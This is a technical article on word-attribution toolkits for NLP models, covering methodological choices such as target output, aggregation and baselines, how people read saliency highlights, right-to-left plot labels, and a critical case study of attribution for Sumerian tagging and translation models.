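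Ferret may go further, since its *Tasks Documentation* includes an example that explains why a tagger gave "York" the label I-LOC in "My name is John and I live in New York". But its overview page still describes a new interface for extra tasks as unfinished work on a separate code branch. The most downloaded version in mid-2026 was 0.4.2, which was already two years old, according to the download tracker pepy.tech's *ferret-xai*. A team should check that the tagging example runs before planning a study around it.

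Captum can handle both tasks, though its PyPI page mentions neither. The user writes a short function that runs the tagger and returns the label scores for one word, then picks a label with the "target" setting. For gradient methods, the user also has to direct Captum to the embedding layer, because a token's number in the vocabulary cannot change gradually.

For translation, Inseq is the easiest choice, and it suits teams with modest hardware because it can load a model in 8-bit precision, which takes less memory. In a small manual check, Sarti and colleagues found minimal differences from full-precision scores. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues added value zeroing and 4-bit loading in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (2024). Development has been slow but continues. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source packages, shows almost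 two years between the release with those features and 0.7.0.

Only Ferret has built-in measures of agreement with human marks. Captum's infidelity measure changes the input and compares the actual effect on the model's output with the effect the attribution scores predict. Its sensitivity measure shows how much the scores change when the input changes very slightly. Interpreto adds or deletes words in order of their scores and tracks how the prediction changes. The Captum and Interpreto measures can be used without an expert, which matters in a language with few readers, but they don't show whether the scores would make sense to an expert.

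A team that has both a tagger and a translation model, as Bansal and colleagues did when they built InterpretLR, must either write its own code around Captum or combine two tools. Combining tools is less work, but each tool has its own defaults, and differences between those defaults can look like differences between the models.

### Which output to explain

Every attribution explains one number, which the user has to choose. Suppose a tagger is labeling "Florence" in "Aunt May lives in Florence". The word "in" adds 2 to the score for B-LOC (a place), "Aunt" adds 3 to the score for B-PER (a person), and the score for O stays at 0. Softmax turns these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities of 0.26 for B-LOC and 0.71 for B-PER, so the tagger wrongly labels Florence as a person.

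The table gives the occlusion score of each clue for six possible choices of output.

| Output explained | "in" | "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the top label, B-PER | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of the top label | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Logit of the correct label, B-LOC | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.21 | −0.53 |
| Loss, −log(probability of the correct label) | −1.75 | 1.11 |
| B-PER logit minus B-LOC logit | −2 | 3 |

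An expert explaining why "Florence" is a place would mark the word "in". Attribution scores for the correct label's logit match that mark perfectly, while scores for the top label's logit don't match it at all. The top label's scores explain the tagger's mistake, and the correct label's scores explain what evidence it had for the right answer. A study that always explains the correct label could therefore report high agreement with experts even if the tagger is often wrong.

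Attributions also depend on whether the toolkit computes them from logits or probabilities. "Aunt" contributes nothing to the B-LOC logit, but it lowers the B-LOC probability by 0.53, because probabilities must sum to 1 and "Aunt" raises the score of a competing label. Poché and colleagues made logits the default in Interpreto to avoid this coupling between labels.

Training is meant to reduce the loss, so a positive score means that the word increased the error. If the user ignores the signs, "in" has the larger score for the loss and "Aunt" for the probability of the correct label. With saliency, the ranking would be the same for both because the gradient of −log p is the gradient of p divided by −p, and p is the same for every word in the sentence. With integrated gradients, p changes along the path from the reference input, so the ranking can change. A loss summed over the whole sentence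 is even harder to interpret because it mixes the evidence for every label.

For translation, Inseq can explain the difference between two outputs. For example, in the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", both "barking" and "crying" are grammatical next words, so explaining why the model predicts "barking" over "crying" highlights the role of "dog" and leaves out whatever only calls for a verb in that form. Sarti and colleagues tried this on their Turkish sentences about occupations. The saliency correlation of 0.25 came from explaining the pronoun the model produced. When they explained the difference between "she" and "he" instead, the correlation with the labour statistics was zero for the occupation word but significant for the Turkish pronoun (0.23). The labour statistic also changed, from how uneven an occupation's sex ratio is to its share of women, so the change in what was explained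 may not account for the whole shift.

A user can also explain the wrong label by accident, because toolkits often identify labels by number. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone debugs an emotion classifier whose highlights look plausible although many of its predictions are wrong, because two data sources number the emotions differently. A small project that combines tagged texts from several archives could easily have the same problem and not notice it from the highlights.

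### From many numbers to one score per word

To get one score per token from a gradient method, the toolkit or the user usually takes the mean, sum or L2 norm across the embedding dimensions. The invented example uses four-dimensional embeddings.

| Token | Scores for the four numbers | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6, −0.5, 0.3, −0.4 | 0 | 0.93 |
| sold | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

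The mean ranks "sold" above "in", whose positive and negative scores cancel to about zero. The L2 norm squares the scores before adding them, so they can't cancel, and "in" scores much higher than "sold". If the expert has marked "in", this setting alone determines whether the top-ranked word matches.

Which one is better depends on the method. The scores from integrated gradients are contributions to the output, so the sum is the natural choice, and a total of zero for "in" means that its contributions cancelled. The mean ranks the tokens in the same order. For saliency, the L2 norm makes more sense, even though it loses the sign, because raw gradients are not contributions. Their mean describes how the output would change if every number in the embedding rose by the same tiny amount, which doesn't correspond to any meaningful change of word.

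Not all toolkits offer this choice. Ferret lists other ways of combining embedding scores as planned work. A related default in Interpreto multiplies the gradient by the input in its gradient-based methods, so a method with the same name in another toolkit may calculate something different. A paper that reports only "gradient attribution" leaves out details readers need to reproduce its scores.

The next step is to merge subwords into words. Suppose "barley" splits into "bar" and "ley", each with an attribution score of 0.20, while "in" is a single token with a score of 0.30.

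| Word | Token scores | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| barley | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| in | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Summing puts "barley" first, and averaging puts "in" first. With contributions, summing is again easier to defend because it preserves the total. With L2 norms, every subword adds a positive amount, so a word can rise in the ranking just because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. This bias is likely to be worse for languages such as Amharic, because tokenizers tend to split their words more often than English words. Averaging avoids the bias but can dilute a word's score when one piece, such as a case ending, is decisive and several others are irrelevant.

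The order of the two steps, adding the pieces and taking the norm, can also change the result. Suppose the embedding scores are (0.3, −0.4) for "bar" and (−0.3, 0.4) for "ley". Adding the pieces first gives (0, 0), which has a norm of 0. Taking the norms first gives 0.5 for each piece and a total of 1. Sarti and colleagues describe the first order in their explanation of Inseq, which lets users chain such steps as they like. For their occupation study, they kept only the first token of longer terms, so the second word of *bilim insanı* ("scientist", literally "science person") doesn't count toward its score.

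Methods that delete words have a similar problem. If removing either "bar" or "ley" makes the word unrecognisable, each piece gets the full drop in probability, and their sum counts the drop twice. Removing the whole word avoids this. Interpreto works at word level by default, because subwords and special tokens are difficult to interpret. Ferret's *Explaining* shows a separate score for each token, including the markers for the start and end of the text. An expert cannot mark those two, so a comparison has to leave them out, along with any importance the model gives them.

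### The reference input

Captum's documentation suggests that a row of zeros can serve as the reference input for many tasks. But attribution scores are measured relative to the reference input, so changing it can change the scores. Suppose a model uses one-number embeddings, the value for "in" is 0.5, and the output rises by 2 for every unit increase in that value. Integrated gradients then gives "in" a score of 2 × (0.5 − reference value).

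| Reference for "in" | Value | Score for "in" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 |
| Padding token | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The word "the" | 0.7 | −0.4 |

All three scores are correct. The word "in" raises the output compared with zero or padding, but lowers it compared with "the". An expert who marks "in" has probably also compared it with an alternative, perhaps another preposition, but highlights don't show which one.

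Users can run the reference input through the model to see whether it is neutral. If a tagger gives a row of padding a 0.6 probability of B-LOC and the real sentence 0.9, the attribution scores sum to only 0.3, and the other 0.6 is not attributed to any word. A tagger trained on a small dataset with many place names could well learn this bias.

GradientSHAP, called Grad-SHAP in the earlier comparison, uses random sampling. In an example on Captum's project page, one input to a toy model scores −0.59 with integrated gradients and −0.15 with GradientSHAP, which took only four samples. With any method that uses random sampling, some of the apparent disagreement with an expert may be noise, so users should fix the random seed and repeat the run with more samples.

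### How people read highlighted words

Toolkits usually show the final scores as coloured highlights, with stronger colours for higher scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read such highlights as intended. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short English review sentences and rated how important one word in each had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so the researchers could use a statistical model to separate the effect of colour from the effects of the words themselves. The model also allowed for differences between participants and between sentences.

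Colour had by far the strongest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so participants did broadly follow the display. But other things affected the ratings too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight characters and then fell. A longer word gets a larger patch of colour, which may explain the rise.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, as if people were partly rating what mattered to them.
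- The same colour counted for less when other words in the sentence had stronger colours.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.

One participant saw that the full stop was red but gave it only a 3, unsure why it would matter. That is the wrong response to the tagger with the full-stop rule, where the odd-looking highlight was the useful one. In studies with experts, it is therefore safer to collect their marks before showing them the toolkit's highlights. An Assyriologist who sees the highlights before marking the line, or who judges only whether they look right, will interpret them in light of their own beliefs.

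A second study asked 25 German speakers about a fact-checking model and collected 3,750 ratings. It confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time, but not the effect of stronger colours elsewhere in the sentence. Capital letters, grammatical role and the word's position also affected the German ratings. The third study collected 9,000 ratings from 60 participants. It replaced the random colours with real integrated-gradients scores for an English sentiment model, and word length still affected the ratings.

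Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies in the third study. Bar charts, which give every word the same space, removed the word-length effect but not most of the others. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors stopped the ratings from drifting over time but introduced a different distortion related to word length. Bars therefore seem better for languages with very long words, though only the German speakers in these studies read such a language. The participants were also laypeople, and experts may be better or worse at setting aside their own view of a sentence.

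### Right-to-left scripts

In some scripts, the labels on a plot of attribution scores can be unreadable. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined plots of SHAP and LIME scores in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are all written from right to left. The scores were correct, but the letters in the labels beside them were often in reverse order. In Urdu, Arabic and Persian, which use the Arabic script, letters that should join were also separated. The fault was in Matplotlib, the general plotting library that draws the charts, so changing the attribution method would not help.

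To measure the problem, they trained simple classifiers for hateful or offensive posts and took 200 important words per language from the explanations. They drew each word as a plot label, had text-recognition software read it back, and calculated the character error rate. This is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace to get back the original word, divided by that word's length. A rate of 0 means the software read the word correctly.

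They compared the default display with their own package, SHAP-RTL, and with a common workaround that joins and reorders the letters before plotting. They also tested two versions of Matplotlib, because version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, overhauled how the library draws text.

| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
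| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The older version of Matplotlib failed by default in all four languages. The workaround fixed three of them but not Urdu, which is usually written in Nastaliq, a style that needs letter shapes the workaround cannot supply. The newer version works by default but is incompatible with the workaround, because it reverses text that the workaround has already reversed. Matplotlib gives no error message when this happens, so a team that updates it but keeps the workaround could publish garbled plots without knowing.

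The remaining errors for Urdu come mostly from the recognition software, which still misread 37% of characters when the researchers gave it larger, correctly drawn words. The test is also weak evidence of how well people can read the labels. Default Hebrew labels had an error rate of 0.842, yet Zia and Malik describe those in one plot as readable, though in the wrong direction. Hebrew letters don't join, so a patient Hebrew reader could probably work them out. Nobody has yet tested how much the faulty labels slow people down or mislead them.

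For most teams, the simplest fix is to install the newer Matplotlib and remove the workaround. Urdu also needs a Nastaliq font, which the user must choose. SHAP-RTL selects fonts automatically and works with both versions, but it draws labels as images that screen readers cannot read, and its plots still run from left to right. Users also have to merge subword scores into whole-word scores before plotting with it, because a fragment of a word in Arabic script has no correct form on its own.

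## The Sumerian case study

Officials of the Third Dynasty of Ur, which ruled in Mesopotamia from about 2112 to 2004 BC, left large numbers of clay tablets recording hides, barley rations and silver. Bansal and colleagues trained models to tag and translate these records. They compared InterpretLR's attribution scores for a few of the models' outputs with a specialist's attributions. The comparison covers one sentence and two short phrases, but they draw several conclusions from it about how the models work.

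### The records and the models

For tagging, the team began with about 25,000 annotated phrases and used a set of labelled names to increase this to 48,000, presumably by putting new names into existing phrases. They expanded the training and test data separately, so many of the roughly 2,500 test phrases are probably artificial too. The longest phrases have 19 words, but Himanshu Choudhary (2020), in *Translation Pipeline for whole Ur III corpus*, notes that most have only one. A one-word phrase has no context to attribute a label to, so a model's attribution can hardly differ from an expert's.

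The table shows how well five kinds of tagger did.

| Tagger | F1, parts of speech | F1, names |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 0.815 | 0.656 |
| Conditional random field with expert rules | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| Recurrent network (Bi-LSTM) with a conditional random field | 0.763 | 0.775 |
| FLAIR, which reads text as characters | 0.499 | 0.187 |
| RoBERTa, a transformer | 0.949 | 0.954 |

A conditional random field adds up weights for features of each word and its neighbours, and picks the most probable sequence of labels. Here, some of the features came from rules that language experts had identified:

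| Clue | What it usually indicates |
|---|---|
| Word starts with "ur-", "lu2-" or "dumu" | Personal name |
| Word contains "{d}" | Name of a person or a god |
| Word contains "ki" | Place name |
| "mu" | A year name follows |
| "iti" | Month name |
| Word ends in "-hul" | Verb |
| "gin" (a unit) beside the word | Noun |

Training sets the weight of each feature, so the model can learn that a rule is unreliable. With these rules, it beat RoBERTa on parts of speech, although the team had first trained RoBERTa on unlabelled Sumerian. RoBERTa did better on names. *GILgaMeSH*, a later student project by Simmons, cites the study as showing that simpler models do better on both tasks, but the study found this only for parts of speech.

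BLEU, the usual measure for translation, scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The best model was an ordinary encoder-decoder transformer with a BLEU of 44.14. Its training data included 32,694 translated sentences from all genres, as well as Sumerian text paired with the model's own translations. It scored 42.23 without that extra text, 41.98 with three batches of it, 44.14 with five and 42.95 with seven, so part of the gain may be luck. Three Assyriologists rated 100 of the best model's translations on a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 3 (good), and the average was 2.50.

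The expert comparison leaves out both the best part-of-speech tagger and the best translation model. Its tagging examples come from RoBERTa, and its translations come from three versions of XLM, a multilingual transformer with much lower scores. The semi-supervised version learned from translated sentences and untranslated text. Models of this kind scored between 26.57 and 30.10, depending on how the team varied the English training text. The two unsupervised versions learned without sentence pairs and scored about 13. The Assyriologists' average ratings for such models ranged from 1.27 to 1.46, closer to "incorrect" than to "helpful".

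Explaining a weak model is a sensible way to find out why it fails, but the results may not carry over to the model people would use. For part-of-speech tagging, the better model, a conditional random field, was also easier to explain, because a researcher can read its weights to see how much "ur-" counts towards each label, without any attribution method.

### How the team got the scores and the marks

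InterpretLR combines gradient methods, including saliency and integrated gradients, with methods that remove words, such as occlusion and Shapley sampling. It also offers layer conductance. The team applied it mainly to encoders. For the translated sentence, the published highlights cover only the Sumerian words, not the English words that the model had already produced.

The toolkit computes those highlights by applying integrated gradients to three embeddings per token, which represent the token itself, its position and the language of the text. If it adds the three scores together, a word's highlight partly reflects the word's position. This could matter in records with a fixed layout, where a model might learn that an entry usually starts with a commodity without learning to recognise the commodity itself.

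The expert worked from the correct English translation and marked the part of the Sumerian text that each English word was based on. The marks therefore apply to the reference translation, not the models' output. When a model produces the right word, the marks and the toolkit's scores explain the same word. But one model produced "255" where the reference has "under", and there is no reason to expect the expert's marks for "under" to match the toolkit's scores for "255".

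### One sentence under three translation models

The sentence is *sze-ba geme2 usz-bar kiszib3 ur-{d}asznan ugula*, or "barley rations of the female weavers under seal of UrAnan the foreman". *Sze-ba* means "barley ration", *geme2* "female", *usz-bar* "weavers", *kiszib3* "seal" and *ugula* "foreman". Bansal and colleagues show each model's output for eight of the English words. They leave out the others because all three models got them right.

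| Reference | Semi-supervised | Unsupervised, varied English text | Unsupervised, original English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| barley | barley | Monthy | Basketoftablets |
| rations | rations | rations | rations |
| weavers | weavers | weavers | weavers |
| under | under | from | 255 |
| seal | seal | seal | seal |
| of | of | of | of |
| UrAnan | Lugalniglagare | Ninlil | weavers |
| foreman | foreman | foreman | female |

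The semi-supervised model got seven of the eight words right, and the two unsupervised models got five and four. For most of these words, the paper's comments on the highlights show whether the model also used the source words that the expert expected.

| | Expected source words | Other source words |
|---|---|---|
| Right English word | "rations", "weavers" and "seal" | "of" in the semi-supervised model |
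| Wrong English word | "Monthy" and "Basketoftablets", both from *sze-ba* | The name UrAnan, for the most part |

"Rations", "weavers" and "seal" are the successes. The authors suggest that the models have learned good representations of these words, which are common in the administrative records. That may be true, but common words are also the easiest to guess. The line has only six Sumerian words, so a highlight placed at random would match a single marked word one time in six. Replacing *kiszib3* with another noun would be a better test. If the model still wrote "seal", it would be relying on the formula rather than the word.

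For *sze-ba*, the unsupervised models used the expected source word but translated it wrongly. This is probably the most useful finding for improving these models, because it suggests that they need to learn what the word means, perhaps from a dictionary, rather than where to look in the source. The authors blame the lack of translated sentences in training. The semi-supervised model correctly produced "barley", and its much higher BLEU scores also suggest that sentence pairs help. The mistranslation "Monthy" (presumably "monthly") could even be close to the right meaning, if the model had learned to connect *sze-ba* with regular payments.

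The authors suspect memorisation where the semi-supervised model correctly produced "of" but used the wrong part of the source. However, they explain that "of", "under" and "from" have no direct equivalents in Sumerian and that even the human annotators mostly infer them from context, so it is debatable which source words are the right ones. The model may also have written "of" because it had just written "seal", and "under seal of" is a natural phrase in such records. In that case, it would have learned a formula rather than recalled a particular sentence. The published highlights cannot distinguish the two because they leave out the earlier English words. Searching the training data for the sentence would be a simple first check.

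All the models got the name wrong, and the paper reports that they largely failed to attend to the right words. Two of the wrong answers are still names, though. Lugalniglagare is another personal name and Ninlil is a goddess, and the Sumerian name contains {d}, which the expert rules associate with people and gods. These models may have picked up the marker and missed the rest of the name. The remaining model wrote "weavers" in its place. If it got that word from *usz-bar*, a highlight on *usz-bar* would correctly explain its output, even though it would count as a miss against the expert's mark for the name.

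Inseq can make each model score the reference translation, which would avoid this problem because the expert's and the toolkit's attributions would then be for the same English word.

### Two tagged phrases

RoBERTa labelled the word in question correctly in both tagging examples, so these examples give no evidence about whether the highlights would expose a bad rule like the invented one about full stops.

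The part-of-speech example is *5(disz) gin2 ku3-babbar*, "five shekels of silver". RoBERTa tagged *ku3-babbar* ("silver") as a noun, and both "gin" and "ku" got positive scores, which fits the experts' rule about units. But the tokenizer had split *ku3* into "ku" and "3", and the number helps identify the sign. Simmons, Diehl Martinez and Jurafsky (2024) explain in *SumTablets* that *e* and *e2*, for example, sound the same but are readings of different signs with unrelated meanings. A highlight on "ku" without its number is therefore hard for an Assyriologist to interpret, and the result could change if the toolkit first merged the pieces into whole signs.

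The other phrase is *mu ur-bi2-lum{ki} ba-hul*, a year name that commemorates the destruction of Urbilum. RoBERTa correctly tagged *ur-bi2-lum{ki}* as a place name, with positive scores for "ur", "ki" and "hul". Bansal and colleagues interpret the expert's marks as showing that "ur" and "ki" are the parts most associated with place names, and add that a verb such as *hul* ("destroy") often follows one. They conclude that RoBERTa detects this pattern and uses it to choose the tag.

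The case for "ki" is the strongest. In this position it is a determinative, an unpronounced sign that scribes wrote to show what kind of word it accompanied. The expert rules also link "ki" to places. However, modern scholars add the braces around it. Zhou and Anderson (2026), in *What Transfers Across Cuneiform?*, point out that transliteration records a scholar's interpretation of the signs, while the Unicode version encodes a determinative like any other sign. A tagger that relies on {ki} therefore relies partly on an Assyriologist's judgment, so agreement between the tagger and another Assyriologist is unsurprising.

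RoBERTa's tokenizer also separated "ki" from its braces, and "ki" without braces can mean something else. On a tablet that Bansal and colleagues reproduce, *ki {d}iszkur-illat-ta* means "from Adda-illat", where Adda-illat is a person.

The case for "ur" is much weaker, because under the experts' rules a word starting with "ur-" is most likely a personal name, like the one in the barley sentence. RoBERTa may have learned Urbilum as a whole word, in which case "ur" would count towards a place only when the rest of the name followed. The method may also tend to credit the pieces of whatever word the model is tagging. The results in the appendix are also mixed, with "ur" having a positive effect in the early layers and a negative effect in the last one.

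If "ur" had scored below zero, the rule about personal names would have made that look sensible too. An explanation that seems plausible whether the score is positive or negative is weak evidence. Two quick experiments would have been more informative. The team could have removed {ki} to see whether the label changed to a personal name, or scored the difference between the place and person labels to see which one "ur" supported.

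### How much the comparison supports

The published comparison has no agreement score, so readers must judge the overlap by eye. The team also didn't test whether deleting the highlighted words changed the output more than deleting other words. InterpretLR already included occlusion, so such a test would have needed little new code.

The paper's Cohen's kappa of 0.673 measures agreement between the Assyriologists' ratings of translations, but only one expert appears to have marked the source words. A second expert might well have chosen differently, especially for "of" and "under". Without a second set of marks, it is unclear how much of a mismatch is due to the model.

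The step count for integrated gradients raises a more serious problem. Bansal and colleagues tried between 10 and 250 steps and found that the scores stopped changing beyond 250, which suggests that the scores were by then close to their exact values. Yet for some inputs they preferred 50 steps. They judged the settings by how much of the score fell on the markers for the start and end of the sentence, presumably preferring less, and described this as a test of both plausibility and faithfulness.

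Comparing the model's attributions with human ones mainly tests plausibility. A person expects the markers to be unimportant, but a model may use them. The team used 50 steps for the integrated-gradients heat maps in the appendix and did not give the number of steps for the barley sentence. If 50 and 250 steps gave different scores, the 50-step scores were probably less accurate, however sensible they looked. Choosing them because they look sensible moves the highlights closer to human expectations before the comparison. The team could instead have checked completeness, which means checking that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for the baseline.

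The error rates are also reported inconsistently. A language expert checked 496 words labelled by the best taggers and found 8 errors in names and 6 in parts of speech. That is 1.6% for names and 1.2% for parts of speech, but the percentages are swapped in the text and in a table. Both rates are low, so the mix-up hardly affects how accurate the taggers appear, but neither rate shows what evidence the taggers used.

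The study shows that attribution is practical for an extinct language with short texts and few readers. It also produced specific hypotheses that a team could check in an afternoon, for example that the unsupervised models find *sze-ba* without representing its meaning. It does not establish that RoBERTa or XLM relies on the same evidence as a specialist.

The researchers could have run a larger comparison without asking the expert for more marks. Only the conditional random field was given the rules, so RoBERTa had to learn any similar pattern from the data. A script could have counted, across all the test phrases, how often {ki} got the highest score in a correctly tagged place name, or how often "ur-" counted towards a personal name. A deletion test would still be needed to show that the model used these clues, but the count would cover hundreds of names instead of one.

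### Sumerian models since 2021

InterpretLR seems to have had little influence on later work with Sumerian. The Cuneiform Digital Library Initiative (CDLI) hosts the code for the models and much of the data. Its description of the *Sumerian-Translation-Pipeline* (2020) lists tagging, name recognition and translation but does not mention InterpretLR. In August 2025 the repository had 30 stars and seven forks, and its code had last changed that April. The code in a companion CDLI repository, *Semi-Supervised-NMT-for-Sumerian-English* (2020), has not changed since February 2023. Rachit Bansal, the paper's first author, later worked with a team at Carnegie Mellon University on evaluating attribution methods.

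Three members of Bansal's team had already worked on an earlier system for translating Sumerian. Punia, Schenk and colleagues presented it in *Towards the First Machine Translation System for Sumerian Transliterations* as the first attempt to translate the language into English automatically. A *Sumerian and Akkadian Cuneiform Language Translator* is now available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For Akkadian, an unrelated language written in the same script, *TabletCraft* (2026) reports a BLEU score of 49.1 after training on 58,126 sentence pairs. This score is not comparable with the 44.14 for Sumerian because the languages and test sentences differ.

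Much of the newer research deals with steps before translation, such as reading the signs. A Sumerian sign has about 22 possible readings on average, weighted by how often each sign occurs, and an Assyriologist must choose among them. Simmons and colleagues paired the signs on 91,606 tablets with scholars' transliterations and trained a model to make this choice. It scored 97.55 out of 100 on a measure of matching character sequences, compared with 61.22 for picking readings at random in proportion to their frequency.

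The human transliterations contain mistakes too. A professor of Assyriology told Simmons that a single team transliterated the administrative records quickly, decades ago, with a number of errors. Those records make up most of the Sumerian data, so a model and an expert who both work from transliterations could agree on the same misreading.

Models that read the signs directly would avoid part of this problem. Zhou and Anderson trained classifiers for parts of speech, names and dictionary forms in Sumerian, Akkadian and Elamite, using either Unicode signs or transliterations. Combining the two gave better results than either alone in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. Researchers could test whether a tagger trained only on signs still uses *ki* as a clue to a place name when no scholar has put braces around it.

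## Human highlights as the reference in several languages

In the Sumerian study, readers had to judge by eye how well the toolkit's scores matched one expert's marks. For living languages, researchers have collected highlights for thousands of texts and calculated agreement scores. Most of these highlights explain a single label for a whole text, such as "positive" or "hateful", which is a simpler task than explaining the tag or translation of one word. Even so, the scores depend heavily on the formula, the length of the texts and who marked the words.

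### How people mark the evidence

Some projects ask annotators to choose a label and then mark the words that led them to it, while others give annotators the correct label and ask which words support it. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses two sets of English film-review sentences, one annotated each way. In the first, about eight crowdworkers judged each sentence, and Brandl and Eberle kept the marks from those who chose the correct sentiment. In the second, two native speakers with linguistic training already knew the sentiment and only had to justify it.

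Stevens and Su (2020) point out in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* that when one person labels a text and another later marks the words that justify the label, those words may differ from the ones the first person relied on. They avoided this by using corrections that professional editors had already made to sentences from scientific papers. The model's task was to predict whether a sentence needed editing. Where an editor had only fixed a spelling or only deleted words, those words were enough to explain the edit, which yielded 8,062 marked edits without any new annotation. An archive that records corrections to its transcriptions could perhaps do the same, but only for tasks where the correction is itself the evidence, so it could not use them to show why "Florence" is a place.

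### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a sentiment model labels the review "Dreadful film, badly acted." as negative. A toolkit scores the review's six tokens, and a person marks two of them.

| Token | Model attribution | Human attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadful | 0.50 | marked |
| film | 0.05 | |
| , | 0.30 | |
| badly | 0.10 | marked |
| acted | 0.03 | |
| . | 0.02 | |

The simplest measures need a yes or no for every token, so somebody has to decide how many of the toolkit's tokens to count. If M is the set of tokens chosen from the toolkit's scores and H is the set the person marked, then

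token F1 = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

intersection over union (IoU) = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

The toolkit's top two tokens are "Dreadful" and the comma. One of them matches the human highlights, so F1 is 2/4, or 0.5. The two sets cover three different tokens, so IoU is one third. Many papers report an "IoU F1", which counts a text as a match only if its IoU passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Under that rule this review does not count as a match, although the toolkit's top word is right.

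Average precision uses the whole ranking and needs no cut-off. It goes down the list and notes the precision, the share of tokens so far that the person marked, each time it reaches a marked one:

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Pₖ is the precision after k tokens, and Rₖ is the share of all marked tokens found by then. "Dreadful" ranks first, where precision is 1, and "badly" ranks third, where precision is 2/3. The average of these two precisions is 0.83.

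Rank-biased overlap also takes account of the order in which a person ranks the marked words. Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, proposed it for attributions because a person ranks only a few words while a toolkit ranks all of them. It compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and gives less weight to each further step:

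RBO = (1 − p) × Σ_d p^(d−1) × A_d

A_d is the share of words the two lists have in common down to rank d. Jørgensen and colleagues set p to 0.68, which puts about 86% of the weight on the first three ranks. If the person ranks "Dreadful" above "badly", the top words match and the top two overlap by half. Assuming the overlap stays at half further down, the score is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the person ranks "badly" first, the score drops to 0.34, while F1 stays at 0.5.

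These numbers mean little without knowing what a random explanation would score. A random pair of tokens from this review has an expected F1 of one third. In general, if the toolkit picks k tokens at random from n and the person has marked m, then

expected F1 = 2km / [n × (k + m)]

With two picks and two marks, the F1 expected by chance is 0.1 for a sentence of 20 words but 0.4 for one of five, and most of the Sumerian phrases have five words or fewer. Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa to F1 for this reason. Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of tokens on which the two sides agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Here they agree on four of six tokens and p_e is 5/9, so kappa is only 0.25.

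| Measure | This review | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1, top two tokens | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| IoU, top two tokens | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Rank-biased overlap, two ranks | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Cohen's kappa, top two tokens | 0.25 | 0 |

Both 0.83 and 0.25 describe the same six scores, though 0.83 looks like a close match and 0.25 like a poor one. A study of short texts should report the random score next to its own score.

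### Film reviews in English, Danish and Italian

Jørgensen and colleagues built the first set of highlights for comparing attributions across languages. They took 250 English sentences from film reviews, translated them into Danish and Italian with Google's software, and corrected about one sentence in six by hand. Native speakers then marked the passages that supported the known sentiment and ranked up to five of the most meaningful words.

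To check whether the highlights were useful, the team asked nine other people to guess the sentiment of 28 examples. They were right 82% of the time with the highlights and 70% without them. This suggests that the highlights show human readers where the sentiment is, though the test was small.

The team trained two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-R, on reviews in one of the languages or in all three. They explained the predictions with LIME and with SHAP, a Shapley-value method. They compared the attributions with the marked passages using ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one (0.5 by chance), and with the ranked words using rank-biased overlap. The table averages over all models tested on each language.

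| Measure and method | English | Italian | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, SHAP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Marked passages, LIME | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Ranked words, SHAP | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Ranked words, LIME | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Agreement on passages is modest, only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. Agreement on ranked words is better than it looks, because a random ranking of a 17-word sentence, the average length in English, would score about 0.15. One reason for the difference is that people mark whole passages. In "A deep and meaningful film", an annotator includes "and" because it joins the two adjectives. In the example scores that Jørgensen and colleagues print for this sentence, "and" has the highest score in English, 2.70, but the Danish *og* has 0.67. The English score counts towards agreement with the marked passage, although "and"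 is little evidence that the film is good.

Accuracy was only weakly correlated with agreement (0.09 for passages and 0.15 for ranked words), explaining no more than about 2% of the variation in agreement. XLM-R was always most accurate on English, even when trained only on Danish or Italian, but its agreement with people was not consistently higher there. Jørgensen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on misleading patterns in English. The models could also be using sound evidence that the annotators didn't mark.

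They also conclude that the models are less "right for the right reasons" in Danish. The Danish scores are lowest in every row of the table, but only by one to three points. With just two annotators per language, slight differences in how they marked the text could produce a gap of that size.

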